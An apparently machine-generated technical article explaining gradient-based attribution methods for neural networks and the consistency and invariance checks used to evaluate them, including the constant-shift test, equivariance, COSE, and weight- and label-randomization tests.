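# Consistency and Invariance Checks for Gradient-Based Attribution Methods

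## Gradient explanations and the two kinds of check

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class from thousands of pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution method tries to explain a single prediction after the fact by giving each pixel, or other input feature, a number that should show how much it mattered. Together these numbers form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map because people usually view it as a heat map of the image. Gradient-based methods compute the numbers using the derivative of a class score with respect to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know which part of a medical image led a network to its diagnosis.

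There is no known correct map to check such maps against. If a map highlights a patch of background, the method may be wrong or the network may depend on the background, and Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that told the two apart. Visual inspection is also of limited help. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. For some methods, the two looked strikingly alike.

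Two modest kinds of test work without a correct map for comparison. A consistency check destroys what the network learned and tests whether the map changes. An invariance check alters something that doesn't affect the predictions and tests whether the map stays the same.

### Five ways to compute a map

The classifier is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^C$ that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. This score is usually the network's output just before scores are converted into probabilities. An attribution method $A$ takes the network and an input and returns a map $A(f,x)$ with $d$ entries.

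The **raw gradient** is the derivative of the score, used as it stands:

$$A_{\text{grad}}(f,x)=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Entry $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ increases by a tiny amount. For a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the map is $(w_1,w_2)$.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each entry by the feature's value:

$$A_{\text{GI}}(f,x)=x\odot\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

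where $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. In the linear model, entry $i$ becomes $w_ix_i$, which is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the score. The price is that a feature with value 0 always receives 0. Where 0 encodes black, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with a different trouble. Take the one-feature network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$ is the commonest nonlinear step in neural networks. The score climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the raw gradient is 0, although the feature produced the entire score. Integrated gradients therefore average the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $r$, such as a black image, to the actual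 input, and multiply by the distance travelled:

$$A_{\text{IG}}(f,x)=(x-r)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with $r=0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. The entries of the map always add up to $f_c(x)-f_c(r)$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral.

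The choice of reference input can change the attribution map substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. The map is $(1/2,1/2)$ with reference input $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with reference input $(1,0)$. Both maps are correct, since each compares the input with a different reference.

**SmoothGrad** averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the input:

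$$A_{\text{SG}}(f,x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A(f,x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The derivative of a real network can fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, so a local average may be more informative than the value at one point. Any method can be used as $A$ on the right-hand side, and if none is named, $A$ is the raw gradient.

**Guided backpropagation** changes the calculation of the gradient itself. Backpropagation obtains the gradient by sending a signal from the output back to the input, layer by layer. Let $R$ be the signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back, and $z$ the value that entered the ReLU on the way forward. The ordinary rule lets $R$ through if $z>0$ and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if $R$ is negative:

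$$R_{\text{passed on}}=\mathbf{1}[z>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R>0]\;R.$$

For $f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the raw gradient is $(1,-1)$, but guided backpropagation returns $(1,0)$, so its map omits $x_2$, the feature that lowers the class score.

### The two requirements

An invariance check starts from a change $T$ that makes no difference to the predictions. $T$ may alter the network, turning $f$ into $f'$, and it may alter the inputs, turning each $x$ into a corresponding input $x'$. If the scores agree on every corresponding pair, the maps should agree as well:

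$$f'_c(x')=f_c(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(f',x')=A(f,x).$$

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) introduced this requirement as "input invariance" in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Their $T$ subtracted 1 from every pixel, and they adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel the shift.

Some changes to the input move its features, and the map should move with them. If an electrocardiogram shifts to the right, the attribution for an important heartbeat should shift too. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, call this equivariance. For a network whose scores do not depend on the shift, they require $A(f,Px)=P\,A(f,x)$, where $P$ is the matrix that does the shifting. They measure equivariance by averaging the cosine similarity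 of the two sides over all the shifts, or over a random sample if there are too many. The average is 1 when the requirement holds exactly.

Changes of unit also complicate invariance checks. Suppose $T$ multiplies every input by 10 and the network is adjusted so that its output stays the same. By the chain rule, each entry of the raw gradient becomes ten times smaller, while gradient times input is unchanged. A similarity measure based only on the ranking of features would not detect the change in the raw gradient, but one that compares values would. An invariance result therefore depends on both $T$ and the similarity measure.

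A consistency check uses a change that wipes out what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two: overwrite the trained weights with random ones, or shuffle the training labels and train the same architecture again. Call the resulting network $\tilde f$, and let $s$ be a measure of similarity between two maps. Then

$$s\big(A(f,x),\,A(\tilde f,x)\big)\ \text{ should be low.}$$

They use CT scans as an example. If researchers assign the diagnoses at random and the explanation stays the same, it explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

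Invariance requires equality, which is an exact target, but the formula for consistency doesn't specify how much the maps should differ. This is one reason researchers need something to compare a score with.

### Why neither check suffices alone

Suppose a method returns the same constant map for every network and every input. No change $T$ can alter the map, so it passes every invariance check, yet it gives no information about the network or the input. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) studied a measure that rewards maps for staying stable under small changes to the input, and found that the best map by that measure was a "vacuous constant explanation". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. The constant map fails a consistency check because it stays the same when the network's weights are destroyed.

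The edge detector is a more realistic example of the same thing. Its output varies with the image, looks sensible, and stays the same when the same constant is added to every pixel. But changing the network has no effect on the output, because the edge detector doesn't use the network.

A method that returns fresh random numbers each time passes every consistency check with about the best possible score, because its maps for the trained and randomized networks have nothing in common. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this for one common similarity measure and concluded that such a check cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the amount of noise in the method. The random method fails an invariance check, because its maps of the same input differ even when nothing has changed.

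A method can pass both checks without explaining anything. For example, a method could use the score $f_c(x)$ to seed a random number generator and return the output as its map. Corresponding inputs have equal scores, so they get equal maps, and a randomized network gives a different score, so it gets a different map. The two checks can give grounds for rejecting a method, but passing both does not establish that a map is right.

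### Why the raw gradient is the usual yardstick

A similarity score of 0.3 means little by itself because it might reflect the method, the network, the images or the measure. Researchers therefore run the same check on a baseline method and compare the scores. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the two checks "Consistency" and "Invariance" in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*. They judged their own method by whether its scores showed "aberrant deviations" from those of the original gradient.

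The raw gradient suits this role because it comes from the model with no added rule. The other methods all modify it. SmoothGrad averages it, gradient times input multiplies it, integrated gradients does both, and guided backpropagation changes how the signal travels. Several of these steps also require a choice that the network does not determine, such as the noise level or the reference input. If a method and the raw gradient get clearly different scores on the same networks and images, the added step is a likely cause.

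There is also a positive case for the gradient. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, trace it to Taylor's theorem. Near a point $x_0$,

$$f_c(x)\approx f_c(x_0)+\nabla f_c(x_0)^{\top}(x-x_0),$$

so the network behaves locally like a linear model whose coefficients are the entries of the gradient.

Yeh and colleagues arrive at the same place from a definition of faithfulness. They perturb the input by $I$, use the map $\Phi$ to predict how much the score will change, and call the expected squared error "infidelity":

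$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Let the perturbation change only feature $i$, by an amount $\epsilon$. The error is smallest when $\Phi_i=(f(x)-f(x-\epsilon e_i))/\epsilon$, where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative. The raw gradient is therefore the most faithful map for tiny changes to one feature at a time, but it can be badly wrong for large changes, as in the flat network above.

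SmoothGrad is a second baseline, mainly for newer smoothing methods. Kindermans and colleagues found that it inherits the behaviour of the method it wraps, so if that method fails an invariance check, the smoothed version fails too. A new smoothing method should therefore resemble SmoothGrad about as much as it resembles the raw gradient. Comparing it with both helps show whether an unusual result comes from smoothing in general or from the new method.

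### Measuring how alike two maps are

The commonest measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $d$ features by their entries in each map, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, $-1$ for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers apply it either to the signed entries or to their absolute values, and the choice can decide the outcome. Here are two maps of five features, with rank 1 for the lowest entry:

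| Feature | Map A | Map B | Rank in A | Rank in B | $\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so $\rho=1-120/120=0$. With absolute values, both maps become 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and $\rho=1$. If map B came from a randomized network, the method would pass the consistency check with the signed correlation and fail it completely with the absolute one. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference in a real image classifier. When they randomized its top layers, the signed correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input fell to about zero almost immediately, while the absolute correlation stayed well above zero.

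Whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value depends on whether the sign carries meaning. In pictures of handwritten digits that are always white on black, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. *SmoothGrad* notes that in photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background produce opposite signs for the same object. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs.

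Rank correlation takes no account of where pixels lie. The structural similarity index, SSIM, does. It compares two maps patch by patch, and for patches $a$ and $b$ its value is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{k_1+2m_am_b}{k_1+m_a^2+m_b^2}\times\frac{k_2+2v_{ab}}{k_2+v_a+v_b}.$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means of the two patches, $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their variances, and $v_{ab}$ is their covariance. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the range of values and keep the fractions stable. The first factor compares average brightness, and the second compares the pattern of light and dark. Identical patches score 1. Patches with unrelated patterns have a covariance near zero, which pulls the product towards zero. The constant map scores 1, but its rank correlation is undefined because all its features are tied.

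The remaining measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs). Here, "gradient" means the change in brightness from one pixel of the map to the next, not the derivative of a class score. The procedure divides a map into cells, 16 by 16 pixels in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The similarity of two maps is the Pearson correlation between their sets of histograms. A high value means that lines and contours run the same way in the same places.

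Adebayo and colleagues compared the raw gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to see what values these measures take for unrelated maps. The averages were −0.0005 for signed rank correlation, 0.0003 for absolute rank correlation, −0.0016 for HOGs and 0.0003 for SSIM. Zero is therefore a reasonable baseline for unrelated maps on all four measures, at least when one of the maps is pure noise.

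Recent work still uses some or all of these measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports absolute rank correlation and HOGs but omits SSIM, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing a network's last three feed-forward layers barely changed SplitLRP's maps, which scored about 1.00 on rank correlation and 0.99 on HOGs.

### Other meanings of "invariance" and "consistency"

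Both words have other uses in the same literature. Implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, requires identical maps for any two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs, even if their internals differ. It is the special case of the invariance requirement in which $x'=x$. The raw gradient satisfies it because a derivative depends on the function, not on how a network computes it.

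Guided backpropagation violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. The networks $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ compute the same function, but at $x=-1$ guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, because it discards the negative gradient at the active ReLU. Gradient times input satisfies the axiom but can still fail an invariance check, because the check may change the input as well as the network.

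The guarantee covers only derivatives with respect to the input. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) studies changes to a network's weights $\theta$ that preserve its function, so that $f_{T(\theta)}(x)=f_\theta(x)$ for every $x$. These changes never affect input gradients, but they can change gradients with respect to the weights. For example, multiplying one weight matrix in a language model's attention layer by $c$ and its partner by $1/c$ leaves every output the same but multiplies their gradients by $1/c$ and $c$, respectively.

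Adebayo and colleagues use "invariance" more loosely, to mean that a method's maps stay unchanged when the model or data changes. In this sense, invariance to randomized weights is a defect.

"Consistency" is even more ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues use it in two senses in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing*. In their experiments it means the randomization check, where lower scores are better. In an appendix it has its statistical meaning, that an estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows. They prove that a smoothed gradient from $N$ random samples has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many samples halve the error. This result follows from the averaging and would also hold for an untrained network. In the theory of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by rules from game theory, consistency is an axiom: if a feature contributes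 at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must not be smaller.

Finally, some authors use "consistency" to mean agreement between models that differ only in the random seed used in training. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measures how much an attribution method's top-ranked words vary between such training runs. It counts similar results as consistent, the reverse of the convention in the randomization check. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps can vary between training runs merely because of starting weights and data order. Some of the difference between a map from a properly trained network and one from a network trained on shuffled labels may therefore come from retraining alone.

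## The constant-shift test of invariance

An engineer can store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or from −1 to 0. The picture is the same either way, and a small adjustment lets a network handle either encoding. A map of the important pixels should not depend on this choice, and the constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues checks whether it does.

### How the first layer cancels a shift

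A neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b_1$, giving $z=w^{\top}x+b_1$. Now add the same vector $m$ to every input and change the neuron's bias to

$$b_2=b_1-w^{\top}m.$$

The neuron's value stays the same:

$$w^{\top}(x+m)+b_2=w^{\top}x+w^{\top}m+b_1-w^{\top}m=z.$$

Making this adjustment for every neuron in the first layer keeps all the scores the same, because the later layers depend on the input only through these neurons' values. If $f'$ is the adjusted network, then $f'(x+m)=f(x)$ for every $x$, and differentiating both sides shows that the gradients are also equal. The construction needs no retraining and leaves all the weights unchanged.

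Take a model with a single linear neuron, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b_1=0.5$, and shift the input $x=(3,1)$ by $m=(-1,-1)$. Since $w^{\top}m=-1$, the new bias is 1.5.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Bias | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Raw gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (4, 0) |

Gradient times input gives the second feature a negative score in one encoding and zero in the other, although the two models make the same prediction for the same case. In general, the attribution map changes by $m\odot\nabla f(x)$, the elementwise product of the shift and the gradient. The map stays the same only if the gradient is zero for every shifted feature.

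### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then changed the first-layer biases to make a second network that takes values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. They compared the two networks' attribution maps by eye, whereas later versions of the test use rank correlation. The lack of a numerical measure hardly matters for methods that pass, because algebra shows that their two maps are equal, but it means the test doesn't show how badly the other methods fail.

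The table shows the results for this uniform shift and for two patterned shifts described below. The patterned experiments did not include the raw gradient or guided backpropagation, but the derivation covers both methods because it holds for any $m$.

| Method | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard or cat added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
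| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector as reference input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, black image as reference input | Same map | Different map |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different map | Different map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

Guided backpropagation passes because it uses only the weights and the sign of each neuron's value, and the shift changes neither. Kindermans and colleagues add that the gradient and similar methods would fail if the two networks had different weights, even if their predictions were identical for every input. This claim is right for guided backpropagation, which lacks implementation invariance, but too strong for the raw gradient, which has it. The two networks' raw gradients can differ only when their predictions match on the data but not in the space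 around it.

MNIST digits are white on black. In the first encoding, black has the value 0, so gradient times input gives the background no attribution. In the second, white has the value 0, so the fully white parts of the digit get no attribution and the background gets the gradient with its sign reversed.

Integrated gradients depends on the difference between the input and the reference input. The black reference image in this experiment has every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset, which is 0 before the shift and −1 after it. This reference shifts with the data, so the difference stays the same. The zero vector stays fixed, so it is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, and the two attribution maps are based on opposite reference images.

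Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the layers and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to $w_ix_i$. In the single-neuron example, it divides the score of 5.5 into (6.6, −1.1) before the shift and (5.5, 0) after it. PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and other colleagues, replaces $x$ in this rule with a direction estimated from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output. Adding a constant to all the data does not change covariances, so the method passes the test for every constant shift.

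### Planting a picture in the map

A uniform shift could easily arise from an innocent difference in preprocessing. But $m$ can also vary from pixel to pixel, as long as it is the same for every image, and this makes deliberate manipulation possible. Kindermans and colleagues first added a picture of checkered boxes to all the digits. The boxes then appeared in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. The black reference input no longer helped, because it is uniform by definition and cannot match a shift that varies across pixels.

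They then worked backwards from a map of their choosing. Suppose someone wants gradient times input to return the map $\hat s$ for a particular image $x$. The shifted image must satisfy $(x+m)\odot\nabla f(x)=\hat s$, and solving for the shift gives

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)}-x,$$

where the division is feature by feature. In the single-neuron example, let the desired map be (0, 4), which gives all the credit to the feature that really lowers the score. The formula gives $m=(-3,-5)$. The shifted input is $(0,-4)$, the new bias is 1.5, the score is still 5.5, and gradient times input returns (0, 4) as planned.

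In the experiment, $\hat s$ was a hand-drawn cat. Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Without the limit, the map would have shown only the cat. They designed the shift for gradient times input, but the cat also appeared in the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and from integrated gradients with either reference input.

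Doing this in practice would require control over both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases. Checking the network's accuracy would not expose the change, since every prediction stays the same. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a handwritten 5, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the same manipulation could go unnoticed in a model for audio or text, where people can't check a map at a glance. Normalizing the data to undo the shift before computing the map would protect many of the methods, but only against shifts that the normalization removes.

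### SmoothGrad and the method it wraps

Suppose the method $A$ that SmoothGrad wraps passes the test, so that $A(f',x+m)=A(f,x)$ for every $x$. The equation then also holds for each noisy copy $x+\varepsilon_i$, and therefore for the average:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A(f',x+m+\varepsilon_i)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A(f,x+\varepsilon_i).$$

If $A$ fails, averaging doesn't repair it. For gradient times input, the two smoothed maps differ by

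$$m\odot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

SmoothGrad's averaging suppresses whatever varies between the noisy copies of the input, but the shift $m$ is the same in every copy, so averaging does not remove it. The results from Kindermans and colleagues were consistent with the algebra. SmoothGrad passed when applied to the raw gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution or integrated gradients with a black-image baseline. It failed when applied to gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation or integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline.

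The equality requires using the same noise samples for both maps. If each map uses fresh noise, even smoothed raw gradients differ slightly, and someone comparing the values might mistake this sampling error for a failure of invariance.

### Should the reference input move with the data?

A serious objection to failing integrated gradients on this test is that its map divides up the difference $f(x)-f(r)$, so the reference input $r$ is part of the user's question. Merrick and Taly (2019) make this argument about Shapley values in *The Explanation Game*. They hold that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately, and that software should not treat them as an implementation detail. If a program grades an essay B+, the student will probably want to know why it did not get an A−, which calls for a comparison with essays that did. *Problems with Shapley-value-based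 explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) puts the general question as "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?"

The choice can affect practical conclusions. Merrick and Taly examined a loan application that a model had rejected. When they compared it with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared it with accepted applications only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

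On this view, the constant-shift test changes the image that the digit is compared with. An all-zero input to the shifted network $f'$ corresponds to the image $-m$ for the original network. For the uniform shift, that is a white image. For the patterned shift, it is a negative of the cat, so a map that compares a digit with it should show a cat. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that holding the zero vector fixed while the data move "lacks fairness". Tan shifted the baseline by the same amount as the images and recovered the original map.

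The repair works for any constant shift $m$. Replacing $x$ with $x+m$ and $r$ with $r+m$ leaves the difference $x-r$ unchanged. The gradient of $f'$ at each point of the shifted line equals the gradient of $f$ at the corresponding point of the original line, so the integral is also unchanged. In the single-neuron example with the patterned shift $m=(-3,-5)$, moving the reference input from (0, 0) to (−3, −5) restores the map (6, −1).

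Tan, however, reports that moving the reference input did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift. This contradicts the algebra, so the most likely cause is some detail of the experiment. Tan's explanation relies on curves of the network's uncertainty over images whose pixels all have the same value. After a cross-shaped shift, the line that matches the original one runs between images that are not uniform, so it does not appear in the curves even though it still exists in the network's input space.

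The property behind the repair has a name, affine scale invariance, and it is older than the constant-shift test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved it for a family of methods that includes the one from which integrated gradients descends. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state it as follows. Let $T$ multiply one feature by a nonzero constant and add another constant. Then

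$$A(x,r,f)=A\big(T(x),\,T(r),\,f\circ T^{-1}\big),$$

where $f\circ T^{-1}$ is the model adjusted to the new units. Applying such a $T$ to each feature in turn covers every constant shift, including the cat. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind, namely those that follow a single path on which no feature ever reverses direction, that has this property and also treats interchangeable features alike.

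Their example is a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Suppose a model's score is 0.1 times the temperature in Fahrenheit, and the temperature is 68°F (20°C). In Celsius, the same score is $0.18\,C+3.2$.

| | Fahrenheit | Celsius |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Raw gradient | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input "0" | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input at freezing point | 3.6 | 3.6 |

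A reference input of 0 means 0°F in one case and 0°C in the other, which are different temperatures. If the reference input is the same physical temperature in both cases, the attribution is the same. The raw gradient passes the constant-shift test but changes with the units. If a model has several features and only one changes units, even the ranking of the features can change. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), neither the zero point nor the units of a feature should determine its attribution. The constant-shift test covers only the zero point, which favours the raw gradient.

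The objection therefore defends the formula for integrated gradients, but not every way of using it. In practice, people rarely choose a reference input for each question. They follow a rule, such as "use zeros" or "use the darkest pixel value", and the heat map doesn't show which reference input was used. The test shows which rules fail under which shifts. Zeros fail for every shift that the gradient picks up, and a uniform black image fails for patterned shifts. The average training image should pass for all of them, since adding $m$ to every image adds $m$ to the average, though it may not be a useful comparison. Gradient times input, which usually has no reference input, can be made to pass in the same way by replacing $x$ with $x-r$ and shifting $r$ with the data.

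### Flips, translations and other symmetries

The constant-shift test requires a second network. Many networks are also insensitive to certain changes in the input, such as moving an object sideways, so the same reasoning can be applied to a single network. Crabbé and van der Schaar built partly on the constant-shift result and extended it to symmetries in images, time series, graphs, point clouds and text.

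Let $P$ be the matrix that carries out the change, and suppose that $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every $x$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(Px)=(P^{-1})^{\top}\,\nabla f(x).$$

If $P$ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, then $(P^{-1})^{\top}=P$ and the raw gradient transforms exactly as the input does. Flips are orthogonal, as are translations that wrap around the image edges. The raw gradient failed the temperature example because stretching is not orthogonal.

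Integrated gradients and gradient times input need further conditions because both multiply feature by feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that they behave correctly if $P$ only rearranges the features and leaves the reference input unchanged. A black image meets the second condition because it stays the same when flipped. The reference input (1, 0) in the earlier example $x_1x_2$ does not. Swapping the two features changes neither the function's value nor the input (1, 1), so the map should be symmetrical, but integrated gradients gives (0, 1). Moving the reference input along with the data again fixes this.

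One study tested explanation methods on classifiers designed to be exactly invariant, so any equivariance score below 1 was due to the explanation. Methods that use random reference inputs scored below 1. For example, a network gave exactly the same probability of "T-shirt" to a picture and a translated copy, but Gradient Shap, which averages gradients using such inputs, produced clearly different maps for the two images.

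Crabbé and van der Schaar's most important result for the use of invariance checks concerns networks that are only nearly invariant. They replaced the part of an image classifier that guarantees invariance to translation and trained the new network on randomly translated images instead. Its predictions remained almost invariant, but the equivariance of its attribution maps dropped sharply. In another network, they tracked both quantities during training and saw the equivariance of the gradient break down while the predictions hardly changed. This can happen because a small change in a function can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a network's output changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. An attribution method may therefore score poorly on an approximately invariant network because it accurately reflects an irregular gradient,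 and Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against inferring how the explanation behaves from how the model behaves.

They also show how to make any explanation invariant by computing it for every transformed version of the input and averaging the results. This suits explanations that should stay the same when the input is transformed, such as a list of influential training examples. An attribution map should move with the input, so each map would have to be moved back to its original position before averaging. Like SmoothGrad, this changes the method, and a perfect invariance score would be a result of the averaging.

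### COSE and changes of lighting

Daroya, Sun and Maji (*COSE*, 2023) apply the idea to variation that occurs in real photographs. They change brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, and they flip, rotate and translate the images. The map should stay the same after a change of lighting. After a flip, rotation or translation, they reverse the movement in the map before comparing. Their "consistency" score is the average SSIM over all cases in which the network's prediction stays the same. Despite its name, it measures invariance, and higher is better.

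What they call "sensitivity" is closer to a consistency check. It is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases in which the prediction changes, either because the image has changed or because they have replaced the network with a copy saved earlier in training. They prefer saved copies to randomized weights because they doubt that anyone can reliably predict how an explanation should respond to artificial damage. COSE, short for "consistency-sensitivity", is the harmonic mean of the two:

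$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}.$$

For a given average, the harmonic mean is lower when the two values are further apart. Values of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.6, but 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. COSE is therefore low for both the constant map, whose sensitivity is 0, and random noise, whose consistency is close to 0.

Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five image datasets and four network architectures, with both supervised and self-supervised pretraining. GradCAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's internal activations, had the highest overall score at 64.66%. Integrated gradients scored 61.33% and SmoothGrad 57.94%. But with ResNet50 on a dataset of similar-looking bird species, GradCAM scored 44.01% and integrated gradients 60.05%. GradCAM's maps tend to cover a broad area, which makes them stable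 but can hide the small details that distinguish similar species.

These figures are harder to interpret than a constant-shift result. In the constant-shift test, every score is exactly equal before and after the shift. COSE includes a pair if the network's classification is unchanged, even though the scores may differ considerably, so part of the difference between two maps can be a correct response to the change in scores. Daroya and colleagues trained their networks on the same transformations, but Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments show that such training can leave gradients far from equivariant.

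Scores also depend heavily on the network. On satellite images, SmoothGrad scored 47.96% with ResNet50 and 62.48% with a vision transformer. That difference of about 15 points is larger than the 10-point difference between the best and worst methods overall. The seven methods did not include the raw gradient, so the results cannot show how much of SmoothGrad's score comes from smoothing.

### From a test to a training target

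*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues that these symmetries should define what it means for a model to be interpretable. Nobody can check a symmetry on every possible input, so the paper proposes compressing the input into a much smaller representation that keeps all the information relevant to the prediction, and checking the symmetry there.

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use equivariance to train the classifier itself. In outline, they add a penalty to the usual training objective when the map of a transformed image differs from the transformed map of the original. They criticize earlier work that applied this kind of penalty to GradCAM and similar maps, because if a map does not reflect what the network relies on, training can make the maps agree while the network still uses different parts of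 the image. They therefore avoid gradients and search for small image regions that are enough to produce the prediction.

On a 100-class set of photographs, Jiao and colleagues' training raised the stability of the maps from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. On the full 1,000-class set, accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another. These gains are modest, but accuracy is measured without any attribution map. Jiao and colleagues trust the attribution method and change the network, whereas an invariance check tests the method on a fixed network. After their training, a high equivariance score for the same method is no longer independent evidence in its favour.

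## The randomized-weights and randomized-labels tests of consistency

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues did the reverse of the constant-shift test. They randomized either the network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the attribution map changed.

### Overwriting the weights

Take a network with layers 1 to $L$, counted from the input to the output. Cascading randomization works as follows:

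1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network and a chosen class.
2. Replace the weights of layer $L$ with random values, compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure its similarity to the original map.
3. Randomize layer $L-1$ as well, leaving layer $L$ random, and compare the new map with the original.
4. Continue until layer 1 is random too.

Each method gets a curve of similarity scores. The early points show whether its maps depend on the layers that turn features into class scores. The last point compares its maps for the trained network with its maps for an untrained one. If the curve stays near 1 to the end, the method gives nearly the same explanation for both networks.

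The cascade randomizes layers cumulatively, so it cannot show how much a map depends on any particular layer. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time, keeping all the others at their trained values, and measured the similarity.

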